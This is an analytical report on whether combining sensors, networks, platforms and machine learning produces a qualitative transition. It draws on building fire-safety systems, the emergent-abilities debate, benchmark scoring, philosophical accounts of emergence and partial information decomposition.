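# Combining sensing, platforms and AI: qualitative transition or sum of incremental advances

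## The claim and the technologies it joins

Technological convergence joins separately developed technologies into systems in which each depends on the others. This report considers four such technologies. Sensing uses devices such as cameras, phones, satellites and meters to turn physical events into data. Connectivity carries the data from one place to another. A platform is a shared digital system that many users, devices or services connect to and build on. Machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program derives its rules from examples, makes predictions from the data.

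Some engineers, consultants and policy writers hold that these four together produce a qualitative transition, meaning that a system starts to do new kinds of things or follow different dynamics, so the old description no longer fits. Sceptics expect a sum of incremental advances, meaning improvements on existing measures, such as earlier warnings or lower energy bills. Either kind of change can be large or small.

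### A building on fire

A fire in a large building shows what each technology does. Most buildings rely on smoke detectors, automatic sprinklers and fixed signs pointing to a particular exit, and there is little time for any of them to work. *Intelligent Evacuation Sign Control Mechanism in IoT-Enabled Multi-Floor Multi-Exit Buildings*, an engineering paper, gives fire temperatures of up to 260 °C within three or four minutes and about 600 °C within five. Flashover, when nearly everything combustible in a room ignites at once, happens at roughly 600 °C.

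Hong Kong Polytechnic University's *Super Real-Time Fire Forecasting Sets a New Benchmark for Urban Resilience* describes a system in which wireless sensors throughout a building measure temperature continuously. Each reading gives the temperature at only one spot. LoRa, a long-range, low-power radio protocol, connects the sensors to a central hub, which collects their readings.

The platform determines who can use those readings. *Checking Information Flow in Cloud-based IoT Access Control Policies (Extended Version)* (2026) describes an imaginary two-floor building in which heating, door access, energy and fire alarms all run through one message broker, a program that passes messages between devices. A smoke sensor publishes its reading under a topic. A cloud service that subscribes to the topic compares the reading with a threshold and, if the level is too high, publishes a message that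 raises the alarm. The sensor needs no direct link to the alarm, so an engineer can add a new service without changing the old devices. *Contributions to the Development of Fire Detection and Intervention Capabilities* reports a similar case on a university campus, where researchers added fire-detection software to air-quality sensors already on the network. Burning common laboratory materials changed the readings drastically and everyday events did not, though the researchers consider the method too immature to replace ordinary alarms.

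Nothing described so far needs machine learning. Decisions rely on a fixed threshold, which can only detect a fire that has already started. Machine learning adds prediction. In *AIoT-powered building digital twin for smart firefighting and super real-time fire forecast*, Xie, Zeng and colleagues combine a sensor network with deep learning and a digital twin, a software copy of the building updated with live data, to forecast a fire faster than it develops.

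The quality of such forecasts depends on the data used to train the model. FlashNet, a flashover predictor that researchers at the US standards institute NIST and the Hong Kong university built with others in 2022, treats a floor plan as a graph, with rooms as points and their connections as lines, so that one model can handle many layouts. The team simulated more than 41,000 fires in 17 kinds of home. According to NIST's *AI May Come to the Rescue of Future Firefighters*, the model reached 92.1% accuracy at best, with 30 seconds of warning, and beat five other machine-learning tools. Because all the fires were simulated, the researchers said they would have to burn real structures with real sensors inside before anyone could deploy it.

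The system then has to act on what it detects. *Leveraging Wireless Sensor Networks for Real-Time Monitoring and Control of Industrial Environments* (2025) proposes a two-way gateway that collects sensor data and sends instructions back, so that the system can cut the electricity and start the sprinklers when it detects a fire, without a person on site. Connected exit signs can change direction where fixed ones might send people towards the flames. Another model can supply the route. NIST's *New AI Model Shows How to Evacuate for Fires* (2026) reports one that finds safe paths through a single-storey floor plan during a fire, with a multilevel version still in development.

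Together, these technologies form a loop. Sensors measure a fire or a crowd, a model forecasts how it will develop, the system opens a sprinkler or redirects people, and the sensors measure the result.

Loops of this sort are old, however. An ordinary sprinkler head senses heat and releases water without a network or computer. The joined system adds the ability to choose between several actions according to what each would probably lead to, and current AI has known weaknesses at this step. *FireWorldBench* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models that handle both text and images can forecast a fire, explain it and judge what an intervention would do. It uses 9,074 questions derived from 520 fire scenarios, 494 of them simulations. The tests showed a gap between answering correctly and explaining why, and limits to what models gain from size alone. Further training on fire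 data substantially improved the base model. *Hybrid AI Agent Merges Fire Forecasting and LLMs for Building Emergency Response* (HEP Journals, 2026) describes a different approach by Xie's group, in which a specialised forecaster follows the fire and a language model communicates with people.

### "Not incremental"

Roberto Morabito, a communications researcher at EURECOM in France, and Mallik Tatipamula, a chief technology officer at the network-equipment maker Ericsson, make the case for a new kind of system in *The Internet of Physical AI Agents* (2026). They describe a transition from the internet of things, the network of connected devices that mostly measure and report, to physical AI agents: drones, robots, vehicles and medical devices that perceive, reason and act in the world without waiting for central control. "This transition is not incremental," they write. They say the internet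 of things disappointed partly because it left action to people and distant servers, so the action came too late to matter.

They name three properties that set the agents apart. Agents act on goals and constraints by themselves. Sensing, communication, learning and control run as one closed loop instead of as separate stages. Agents also interact directly with one another, whereas older devices mostly reported to a cloud service. In their wildfire example, drones patrol a forest, several of them work together to locate the source of smoke, nearby computers predict the spread from local wind and vegetation, and ground robots and aircraft put the fire out.

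They attribute the timing to several constraints easing at about the same time. Phones, vehicles and industrial controllers now carry chips that run AI models on the device, so decisions need not wait for a distant data centre. Generative models, the kind behind chatbots, can break a task into steps and give machines from different makers a common way to reason about it. Low-power electronics and energy harvesting, which draws power from light, heat or vibration, extend a device's working life from months to years. Newer mobile networks can keep delay within a fixed limit, which control loops need, and are beginning to double as sensors. They argue that each advance matters on its own, but that all of them are needed to close the loop between perception and action.

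The article is thin evidence because it supports its architecture with scenarios and gives no measured result from a deployed wildfire fleet or self-organising factory. It also overstates the contrast with the past. Morabito and Tatipamula write that connected fire detectors could detect smoke but not respond, yet connecting a detector to a pump takes only a gateway and a threshold, with no agent. If there is a difference in kind, it has to come from choosing among actions and coordinating many machines, since acting on a reading is not new. Their main worry is that early design mistakes could become permanent, because AI models change within weeks while the machines that carry them stay in service for years or decades. This mismatch also affects how fast any transition could go.

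### Where the idea comes from

The economist Nathan Rosenberg gave "technological convergence" an early and rather different meaning. In *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910* (1963), he studied the machines that American factories used to cut and shape metal, and found that industries with unrelated products faced the same mechanical problems. The Smithsonian historian Eric Hintz illustrates this with Hartford, Connecticut, where mechanics learned precision manufacturing at Samuel Colt's revolver factory and took the methods elsewhere. Hintz notes that shaping a revolver's trigger was not so different from shaping a sewing machine's bobbin. One of the mechanics, George Fairfield, came to run a sewing-machine company, which agreed in 1878 to build 50 bicycles for Albert Pope.

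Know-how converged in Hartford, but the products, such as sewing machines and bicycles, did not depend on one another to work. This makes Rosenberg's work awkward support for a claim of sudden transition, as does his complaint that economists were so taken with dramatic breakthroughs that they neglected the cumulative effect of small innovations. In *Technological change in ICT*, the economist Timothy Bresnahan (2019) applied Rosenberg's idea to computing and found that it fitted markets where the main customers are technologists. Rosenberg's analysis treats innovation as purely technological, and Bresnahan found that this assumption fails in commercial markets, where most of the value arose. There, difficulties at the boundary between technical and commercial innovation change where knowledge builds up and how far firms share technical advances.

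"Convergence" came to stand for the future in 2002, when Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge edited a US report on nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science, soon abbreviated to NBIC. The report promised that the four together would enhance human abilities. The OECD's *Challenges and Opportunities for Innovation through Technology* (2014) describes NBIC as a vision rather than an observed trend, and cites a European study's argument that it served mainly to win funding for nanotechnology.

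The OECD then drew a distinction that is still useful. "Converging technologies" is an umbrella term for groups of technologies with potential links, and policymakers use it when they discuss priorities and funding. "Technology convergence" refers to particular cases in which the technologies have already been joined and people can examine the result. Morabito and Tatipamula's wildfire fleet falls under the first term, while the campus air-quality network, though modest, falls under the second.

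The best-known current scheme is the "3C" framework of combination, convergence and compounding, which the World Economic Forum introduced in its *Technology Convergence Report* (2025), written with the consultancy Capgemini. In this framework, technologies combine, value chains (the firms and steps that turn inputs into a product) converge around them, and capabilities compound as adoption spreads. The report credits the economist W. Brian Arthur, who argued that new technologies arise from combinations of existing ones and then serve as parts for later ones.

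In April 2026, the World Economic Forum's *Technology Convergence* (2026) revised the scheme. It now describes the three Cs as parallel cycles that are always active, and calls it incomplete to read them as successive stages. In its example, cloud computing and connected devices together made it affordable to connect factories. Industrial platforms spread as a result, connection became a commodity, and competition moved to AI models that turn machine data into decisions. This history is plausible, but the revised scheme no longer predicts what comes next, as a sequence of stages would, because three cycles that are always active are compatible with almost any course of events.

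Many of the people making these arguments have something to sell. Ericsson makes the networks that Tatipamula's agents would run on. Capgemini advises companies on adopting new technology; its chief executive co-signed the preface to the 2025 report, and one of its vice-presidents, Kary Bheemaiah, helped write the Forum's article on the 2026 findings. Climate Control News' *AI-powered building operations* (2026) covers a Honeywell product launch pitched as a way to speed the move from automation to autonomy. These interests don't make the claim false, but they are a reason to give more weight to test results than to promotional language. The test results are not always independent either, since the university groups with fire systems often test their own work.

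### The argument in five premises

"Joining these technologies changes everything" is too loose to test. It breaks down into five claims, each of which could be true or false.

1. *The parts are now cheap and good enough to join.* For this to hold, an owner must be able to buy and run the whole system for less than it is worth, and the chain must work as a whole. Reliability is easy to overrate here. If sensing, network, forecast and action each work 95% of the time and fail independently, all four work together only about 81% of the time.

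2. *Joined, they do what none does alone.* On a weak reading this is true of every machine, since a bicycle does what a wheel cannot. The strong reading needs an ability that vanishes when any one part is missing and that is not just more of what a part did before. Redirecting a crowd according to where the fire will be in a minute is a fair candidate.

3. *The gains reinforce each other past a threshold.* This requires feedback. More instrumented buildings would have to yield more fire data, the data better forecasts, and the forecasts more buyers, with each round returning more than the one before. If each round returns less, growth dies away.

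4. *The effect is large enough to change society.* A good result in one field will not do. The US had 3,790 civilian fire deaths in 2022, by the figures in the exit-sign paper. Preventing every one would be a great achievement and would leave most of American life as it was. The premise needs effects across many sectors, or in a few that the rest depend on.

5. *Study of the separate parts would not reveal it in advance.* Here somebody with full knowledge of each component, and no experience of the joined system, would have to get the outcome wrong. An engineer with the specifications for the sensors, the network and the forecasting model could probably foresee most of what the fire system does. How a frightened crowd will treat a sign that has just changed direction is harder to read off any specification.

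Proponents do not all assert the same premises. Morabito and Tatipamula assert the first, second and fourth, and touch on reinforcement only when they mention machines that learn across a whole fleet. The Forum's "compounding" is a version of reinforcement. Kuang and Bheemaiah make the claim about foresight most plainly in *What technology convergence looks like in practice*, where they write that intersecting technologies unlock capabilities that "cannot be understood through any single lens".

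Accepting one premise also doesn't commit anyone to the rest. A fire chief could agree that the joined building does something new but deny any reinforcement, because each building's owner has to pay for a separate system and gains little from the neighbours' systems. An economist could expect thousands of ordinary improvements to transform society, accepting the fourth premise but rejecting the second and third. The transition counts as qualitative only if at least one of those two holds, and either is enough. New abilities would mean that the system does new kinds of things, and reinforcement past a threshold would mean that it follows different dynamics. Someone convinced of both could still reject the fifth premise, on the ground that a competent engineer with all the specifications would have predicted the result.

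## What would count as a qualitative transition

All five premises depend on the word "qualitative", which people often use for any change that impresses them. In particular, they may mistake a change for a qualitative one because it is large, fast, sudden or surprising. A change can have any one of these features without the other three, and without being qualitative.

A change can be large, fast, sudden or surprising without being all four. The biggest container ships carried fewer than 5,000 standard containers around 1990 and carry about 24,000 today, but that growth took three decades, anyone could follow it in the shipyards' order books, and the ships still do what they did before. A phone on a fast charger gains half its charge in half an hour, which is fast, but the gain is small, smooth and as advertised. The price of a postage stamp changes suddenly, but only by a few pence and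 on a date announced months earlier. In 1938 a South African museum curator found a coelacanth, a fish that biologists had thought extinct for some 66 million years, in a trawler's catch. This astonished zoologists, though nothing about the fish had changed.

Learning to read is a qualitative transition for a child because it lets them do a new kind of thing. This is true even though it takes a few years, happens in small steps, surprises nobody and matters mainly to one household.

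### Three tests

The functional criterion is the strong reading of the second premise. It requires the joined system to do something that no part would do, however much that part improved on its own measure. For example, even a perfect smoke detector would not choose an exit for anyone. The criterion's weakness is that the result depends on how the job is described. If the job is "getting people out alive", the joined system does the same job as a fire bell in 1900, but if jobs are described as narrowly as "choosing exits from a one-minute forecast", almost any software update looks new. The best protection is to list beforehand what existing systems can do and to describe the new ability at the same level of detail.

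A change in a system's dynamics is qualitative if the old rule for its behaviour fails even with new numbers. On a quiet motorway, each extra car raises the number of cars that pass per hour. Beyond a certain density, traffic becomes congested and each extra car lowers that number. Adjusting the numbers in the old rule cannot correct the forecast, because the relation has changed direction.

One test of a qualitative transition is whether removing the new technology would restore the old state at roughly the cost of installing it. An owner who removes predictive exit signs after a week gets the old building back. But if architects have since put up towers with fewer staircases because they trusted the signs, removing the signs leaves those towers dangerous.

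A change can pass any one of these tests alone. In their first week, the exit signs pass only the function test. A traffic jam passes only the dynamics test, because the road gains no ability and the jam clears by evening. Burning a tonne of coal is irreversible, but it changes neither what a furnace does nor how it behaves, so irreversibility alone does not make a change qualitative. A change is qualitative if it passes the function test or the dynamics test. The reversal test then shows how long people would have to live with the result.

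### Major transitions in evolution

Biologists have a stricter definition of a change in kind. In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry identified events after which units that once reproduced independently could reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Genes joined into chromosomes, single cells into bodies, and solitary insects into colonies with sterile workers. The complex cells of animals and plants arose when one ancient microbe came to live inside another. The inner microbe's descendants, the mitochondria, now supply the cell with energy. Natural selection came to act on the pair as one unit because neither could reproduce without the other.

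Such a transition passes all three tests. Mitochondria have lost most of their genes, many of them to the host cell's nucleus, so they could not return to independent life even if selection favoured it.

In 2025 the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg proposed that humans and AI might come to form a unit of this sort. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?*, they think this could happen through growing interdependence, as AI structures behaviour, shapes thinking and fosters reliance. A press release published by the German science news service idw adds that the outcome would depend less on the technology than on how societies, governments and institutions shape the relationship. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, Rainey set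 out the conditions in follow-up work in 2026. Human-AI systems would have to vary, reproduce and pass on their organisation, so that selection acts on the combined system. It would not be enough for AI to change which people have more children.

No such transition has happened yet. Someone whose AI service closes tomorrow may lose a lot, possibly a job, but can still have children, and the company copies the AI without regard to any family line. The proposal is more useful as a standard than as a forecast, because we could observe the point at which one partner can no longer continue without the other.

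### How a measure can make a jump

Technology has few sharp criteria for a qualitative transition. People usually look for a break in a curve, but the choice of what to plot can produce one.

An AI agent is a system that acts towards a goal over many steps. If it gets each step of a 50-step task right with probability *p*, errors are independent, and any error ruins the task, the agent completes the task with probability *p*⁵⁰.

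| Accuracy per step | Success on 50 steps | Average steps to the first error |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 10 |
| 95% | 7.7% | 20 |
| 98% | 36% | 50 |
| 99% | 61% | 100 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 1,000 |

When an agent's accuracy per step rises from 90% to 99%, its error rate falls tenfold and its chance of completing a 50-step task rises more than a hundredfold. The agent has an even chance of completing a task of *n* steps when its error rate per step is about 0.69/*n*, or 1.4% for 50 steps. Longer tasks require lower error rates, so one smooth improvement can look like a series of separate breakthroughs as tasks of 10, 50 and 500 steps come within reach one after another.

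The jump is still real for some users. A client who pays only for finished work has no use for an agent that succeeds once in 200 attempts, but may have plenty of use for one that succeeds three times in five.

The same rise can happen without any improvement in the steps. Suppose the agent still gets one step in ten wrong, but an engineer adds a second program that catches and repairs nine out of ten errors. Uncorrected errors drop to 1% per step, and success rises to the same 61%. Here the gain comes from combining two programs, and a single mistake no longer has to end the task. The success rate alone is not enough to tell which change produced the rise.

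### The dispute over "emergent abilities"

Researchers who study language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, have argued about such curves since 2022. That year Jason Wei and colleagues defined emergent abilities as ones that large models have and small models lack, so nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the small models. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) describe a standard example, the addition of three-digit numbers. A model with 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

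Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps might result from how the models were scored. Scoring by exact match gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit. When they used continuous measures, such as the probability a model assigned to each correct piece of the answer, the improvement was mostly smooth. As a rough illustration using the addition figures, if an answer has four digits, each with the same independent chance of being right, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to about 32%, 53% and 95% accuracy per digit. The largest model is also 13 times the size of the middle one, so the score could have risen gradually across the wide gap in the data.

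Du and colleagues (2024) did not accept that the choice of measure explained everything. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, they tested models at intermediate points in training on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions and plotted the results against pre-training loss, a model's error at predicting text. They measured accuracy and two continuous quantities: the probability a model gave to the right answer, and the Brier score, which squares the gap between predicted probabilities and the truth. All three improved markedly once the loss fell below a certain level.

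In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained addition models repeatedly from different random starting points and scored each by its largest error on any part of the answer, again a continuous measure. The scores still fell into two clusters, so an average over many runs could rise smoothly even though each model either had the skill or lacked it. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports breaks that lined up across several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, and interprets them as real reorganisation, though its evidence comes from small models.

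Krakauer and colleagues hold that emergence requires no abrupt change, although most of the roughly 100 papers surveyed in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) equate the two. Engineers can describe a fluid by its pressure and flow and ignore its molecules, and that description doesn't depend on any sudden event. Krakauer and colleagues instead require that a network form simpler internal variables that it computes with, which outward behaviour alone cannot establish. They would not call it emergence if a half-written program went from useless to working when its last control loop was added.

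They point to a better kind of evidence in Guth and Ménard's work on a convolutional network, a design common in image recognition, but regard the case for large language models as incomplete. As the convolutional network improved, the statistical pattern of its weights changed form at a particular point. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), a review of the dispute, adds that a continuous measure does not settle the matter either, because someone still has to decide what score counts as mastering the task.

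In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness as contested. The dispute has at least separated two questions that were confused in 2022: how sharply a score jumps, which depends heavily on the scoring rule, and whether the network reorganises internally. The best evidence of internal reorganisation comes from models much smaller than the ones people use.

### Hard cases

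Cooling a kilogram of water from 20 °C to 0 °C removes about 84 kilojoules of heat, and its temperature falls steadily. Freezing it removes another 334 kilojoules while the temperature stays constant. The equations for flowing water don't apply to ice, so freezing passes the dynamics test. Freezing is also predictable to a fraction of a degree and easily reversed, so a qualitative change doesn't have to be surprising or lasting. It is a limited model for AI because, as Krakauer and colleagues note, temperature is a single quantity, while the "scale" of a language model combines vast amounts of text and billions of interdependent parameters.

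Economic historians such as Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley estimate that British income per head grew by well under 1% a year between 1760 and 1830, during the Industrial Revolution. At 0.5% a year, income takes about 140 years to double. By the usual account, most earlier gains in output had gone into feeding a larger population. During the nineteenth century, however, Britain's population more than tripled while income per head kept rising. The change fails any test of suddenness, since nobody can name the year it happened, but it passes the dynamics test because the old relation between population and living standards no longer held. It also passes the reversal test, because the farming of 1760 could not have supported the population of 1900.

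Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), which accompanied a paper in *Nature*, reports three-day forecasts of a storm's track, strength and wind extent that are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The gain equals about a decade of progress at the earlier rate, which makes it a discontinuity in the sense of a sudden jump measured in years of past progress. Some of the gain was also surprising, because the model uses data 100 times coarser than traditional models do, and its developers do not fully understand why that is enough.

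AI hurricane forecasting seems to be an incremental advance, because DeepMind's model predicts where a storm will go and how strong it will be, as its predecessors did. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana in October 2026, while DeepMind's model pointed from the start to the western Florida Panhandle, where the storm came ashore. The meteorologist Michael Lowry told Meszaros that no computer model had ever performed better, but he also writes in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) that AI "continues to chisel away" at the forecasting problem. Dan Brown of the US National Hurricane Center says in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that single models can swing wildly from one forecast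 to the next, so specialists still decide which to trust.

*WeatherNext 3* ties sensing and machine learning more closely together than earlier AI weather models, which started only from a processed estimate of the atmosphere. It also takes in the latest satellite data and can begin a new forecast every hour. It is still a forecasting model, so a qualitative transition would have to come from what people do with longer warnings. If a city needs 60 hours to evacuate, and reliable warning goes from 48 hours to 72, officials can order an evacuation that there was previously no time to complete. The forecast, roads and officials together would then pass the function test, although the model by itself does not.

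ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games that come with no instructions, so an agent has to work out both the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve all the games and that the best AI model at launch in March 2026 scored 0.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on the standard setup. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (both 2026).

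The scoring rule makes this rise steeper. For each level, the organisers divide a human baseline number of moves by the agent's number and square the result. An agent that needs twice as many moves as the human gets 25%, and one that needs five times as many gets 4%. The organisers stop an agent at about that point, so anything slower gets zero. Halving the number of moves can raise a level's score from zero to 4% for a very slow agent, and from 25% to 100% for one that needs twice as many moves as the human. Later levels also count for more, and an agent reaches them only by finishing the earlier ones. Solving just the first of five levels earns at most a fifteenth of a game's score.

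The test setup matters as much. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official program threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record as the game continued. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the record raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with an adapter that does much the same. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely repeated leap from 7.8% to 99.9% compares two different setups, and that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached about 99% on the public games with existing, unchanged models, using a program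 that has the model write each game's rules as code, check the code against what happens, and plan with it.

Still, AI agents gained a new ability between March and September. In March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, running inside the same hand-built program, could score 97.1% on one game and zero on another. ARC Prize reports that in September, Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. No agent in March could learn almost any such game efficiently at first sight, so the change passes the function test. The curve makes the change look more abrupt than it was, and part of the ability came from joining a model to a working memory. The benchmark provides no evidence on the other two tests.

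### Small steps and changes of kind

Britain's growth and the ARC-AGI-3 scores both came from many improvements rather than one decisive step. Engineers improved engines, looms and furnaces a little at a time, and AI developers improved models, memory and test programs within a few months. Each gain could be measured on an existing scale. A change can be both a sum of incremental advances and a qualitative transition, because the first describes how the change happened and the second describes how the end differs from the start. It is only the first if the small steps leave the system doing the same things by the same rules, as they did with container ships. The advances in sensors, networks, platforms and AI could therefore each be modest and still add up to a qualitative transition.

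## When a combination does more than its parts

People who accept the second premise, that combined technologies do things none of them does alone, often say that the whole is more than the sum of its parts. Philosophers and information theorists have each defined that phrase exactly. Both definitions are easy to satisfy, so meeting them gives only limited support to a claim of convergence.

### Heaps and circuits

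The philosopher of biology William Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, approaches the phrase from the other side and asks when a whole is nothing more than the sum of its parts. He calls a property of a whole aggregative if it meets four conditions:

- Swapping: the property stays the same when parts trade places or when equivalent parts replace them.
- Size: adding or removing parts changes how much of the property there is, but not what kind of property it is.
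- Reassembly: the property survives when someone takes the whole apart and puts it together in another grouping.
- Linearity: the parts neither help nor hinder one another in producing the property.

Mass is the only example in Wimsatt's table that meets all four conditions. Kistler, in *The Material Mind*, uses a pile of stones, which weighs the same however it is stacked, split or reshuffled. The stability of a stone arch is different, because the arch falls if one stone is removed. Even volume fails, since salt dissolved in water takes up less room than the salt and the water did separately.

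His clearest example of a failure is an electronic oscillator. An engineer connects a coil, a capacitor and a resistor in a loop with a voltage source, and the current can swing back and forth at a definite rate, though no component does this by itself. If the resistance is small, the rate is 1/(2π√(LC)), where L is the coil's inductance and C is the capacitor's capacitance. A coil of one millihenry and a capacitor of one microfarad give about 5,000 swings a second. The swinging stops without the capacitor, so it fails the size condition. It also fails the linearity condition, because the coil and the capacitor pass energy back and forth. But changing the order of the components around the loop makes no difference, so a property can meet one condition and fail others.

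Wimsatt defines emergence as the failure of any of the four conditions. Emergence in this sense is "the rule, rather than the exception", and it isn't mysterious. The formula predicts the oscillator's frequency from the parts and the wiring before anyone builds the circuit, so the frequency depends on organisation but is fully explained by the parts and wiring. Wimsatt concedes that critics could fairly call this a very weak notion of emergence, but defends it as the one working scientists use. *Aggregativity* (1997) had already argued that most philosophical accounts wrongly make emergence incompatible with explanation from the parts.

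He also warns that properties often look aggregative only because someone has simplified them. The total gain of a row of amplifiers is the product of their separate gains, regardless of their order, but only if each one is perfectly linear. Real amplifiers distort very weak and very strong signals, so their order matters. The same warning applies to the fire system's 81% reliability, which is calculated as if its four links fail independently. The figure is too pessimistic if the same power cut tends to disable several links at once, and it doesn't account for a fire that destroys the sensors and the radio hub together.

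### The stronger claim

Some philosophers mean much more by emergence. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if nobody could deduce the truths about it, even in principle, from the truths about the level below. It is weakly emergent if those truths are merely unexpected. His standard example of the weak kind is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules. Few people would guess from the rules that patterns called gliders travel across the grid, but anyone with the rules and the starting position can calculate their movement.

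Chalmers's weak emergence therefore differs from Wimsatt's emergence. The oscillator's behaviour depends on its organisation but would not surprise an electrical engineer. In an early note that he appended to the paper, Chalmers called emergence a psychological property, since what counts as unexpected depends on the observer. Wimsatt's version depends on the system and how one divides it into parts, which makes it better for testing a claim about technology.

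Strong emergence has a poor record outside the philosophy of mind. In 1925 the philosopher C. D. Broad argued that even a "mathematical archangel" able to perceive the structure of atoms could not predict the properties of silver chloride without having observed samples. Kistler recounts how quantum mechanics, which arrived at about the same time, let physicists derive the stability of the hydrogen molecular ion, two protons sharing one electron, from general laws. The derivation needs the laws by which the particles interact as well as the facts about each particle alone. Broad's position holds only if "complete knowledge" of the parts leaves out how they interact. The fifth premise has the same ambiguity, so anyone who says that studying the separate parts would miss something has to say whether that study covers their interactions.

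Most physicists seem to hold the weak view, according to an impression reported in *Emergence* (2025), although Ellis and Drossel argue for strong emergence in condensed matter, the physics of solids and liquids. According to *What is emergence, after all?* (2025), scientists who use the word almost always mean the weak kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* explains that weak emergence is compatible with physicalism, the view that physical facts fix all the others, while strong emergence is not. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the one clear case of strong emergence. He expects that a being with unlimited powers of calculation could deduce everything else, including economics, from all the physical facts and all the facts about consciousness. The argument that sensors, networks and AI will form a system of a new kind does not require strong emergence, so rejecting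 strong emergence does not refute it.

### Counting the information

Wimsatt's conditions test whether a property depends on how the parts are organised, but they do not measure how much a combination adds. Partial information decomposition, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed in 2010, measures that amount in bits. One bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The information I(X; Y) is how much learning X reduces uncertainty about Y on average.

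Suppose two sources, X₁ and X₂, carry information about an outcome Y. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, set out how the total splits into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

Redundant information is available from either source alone. Unique information comes from only one of them, and synergistic information only from both together. Each source alone therefore gives its unique part plus the redundant part:

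I(X₁; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁

I(X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₂

That makes three equations for four unknowns, so the data cannot determine the split without an added rule for one of the unknowns. A common rule sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two single-source amounts.

Pure synergy can be identified without an extra rule. Suppose Y is whether two fair coin tosses differ (their exclusive-or). Each coin alone gives 0 bits about Y, because someone who sees only that coin still has an even chance of guessing Y. Both coins together determine Y, which is 1 bit. For each coin, the redundant and unique parts cannot be negative and add up to zero, so all of them are zero and the whole bit is synergy.

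Finding a position from distances looks like the same thing. Three beacons stand in a large hall, the second 3 metres east of the first and the third 4 metres north of the first. A phone is 5 metres from the first beacon, so it is somewhere on a circle around that beacon. It is also 4 metres from the second, and only two points on the circle fit, one 4 metres north of the line through those two beacons and the other 4 metres south. The phone is 3 metres from the third beacon, while the southern point is about 8.5 metres from it, so the phone is at the northern point.

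No single reading fixes the position, but each one rules out most of the floor. If the readings are exact, the amounts of information in each reading always add up to at least the amount in all of them together, because whatever two readings share is counted twice. The combined readings can therefore fix the position without containing more information than the sum of the separate amounts.

Whether sensors do more together than separately also depends on the question. Suppose a person is equally likely to be in any corner of a square floor. A beacon halfway along the east wall separates the eastern corners from the western ones, and a beacon halfway along the north wall separates north from south. Identifying the corner takes 2 bits, and each beacon supplies one, so their contributions simply add up. Now suppose there are staircases in the north-east and south-west corners, and a rescuer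 only wants to know whether the person is next to one. Either reading alone leaves the chance at one half, but the two together give the answer, so for this question the same sensors supply a full bit of synergy.

Synergy has a drawback in safety-critical systems, because information that exists only in the combination is lost when one source fails, whereas redundant information survives. Riedl and Rosas describe this as a trade-off between efficiency and robustness. They also point out that parts must differ to produce synergy, since copies can only repeat one another. Ten identical smoke detectors on one ceiling, for example, provide redundancy, which is useful for fire safety.

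### Ten agents and a hidden number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) uses this method to test whether a group of AI agents is more than a collection of individuals. Ten agents each propose a whole number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents do not see one another's guesses or know how large the group is. They learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

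Identical agents can get stuck. If the target is 64 and ten agents all guess 6, the total is 60. If they all then move to 7, the total is 70, and the group can alternate between the two totals indefinitely. It succeeds only if some agents change their guess while others keep theirs. In 7,150 preliminary games, each additional member cut the odds of success by roughly 8%.

In the main experiment, Riedl ran 200 groups of agents in each of three conditions, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In the first, agents received only the rules. The second also gave each agent a persona with a name, an occupation, a personality and values. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

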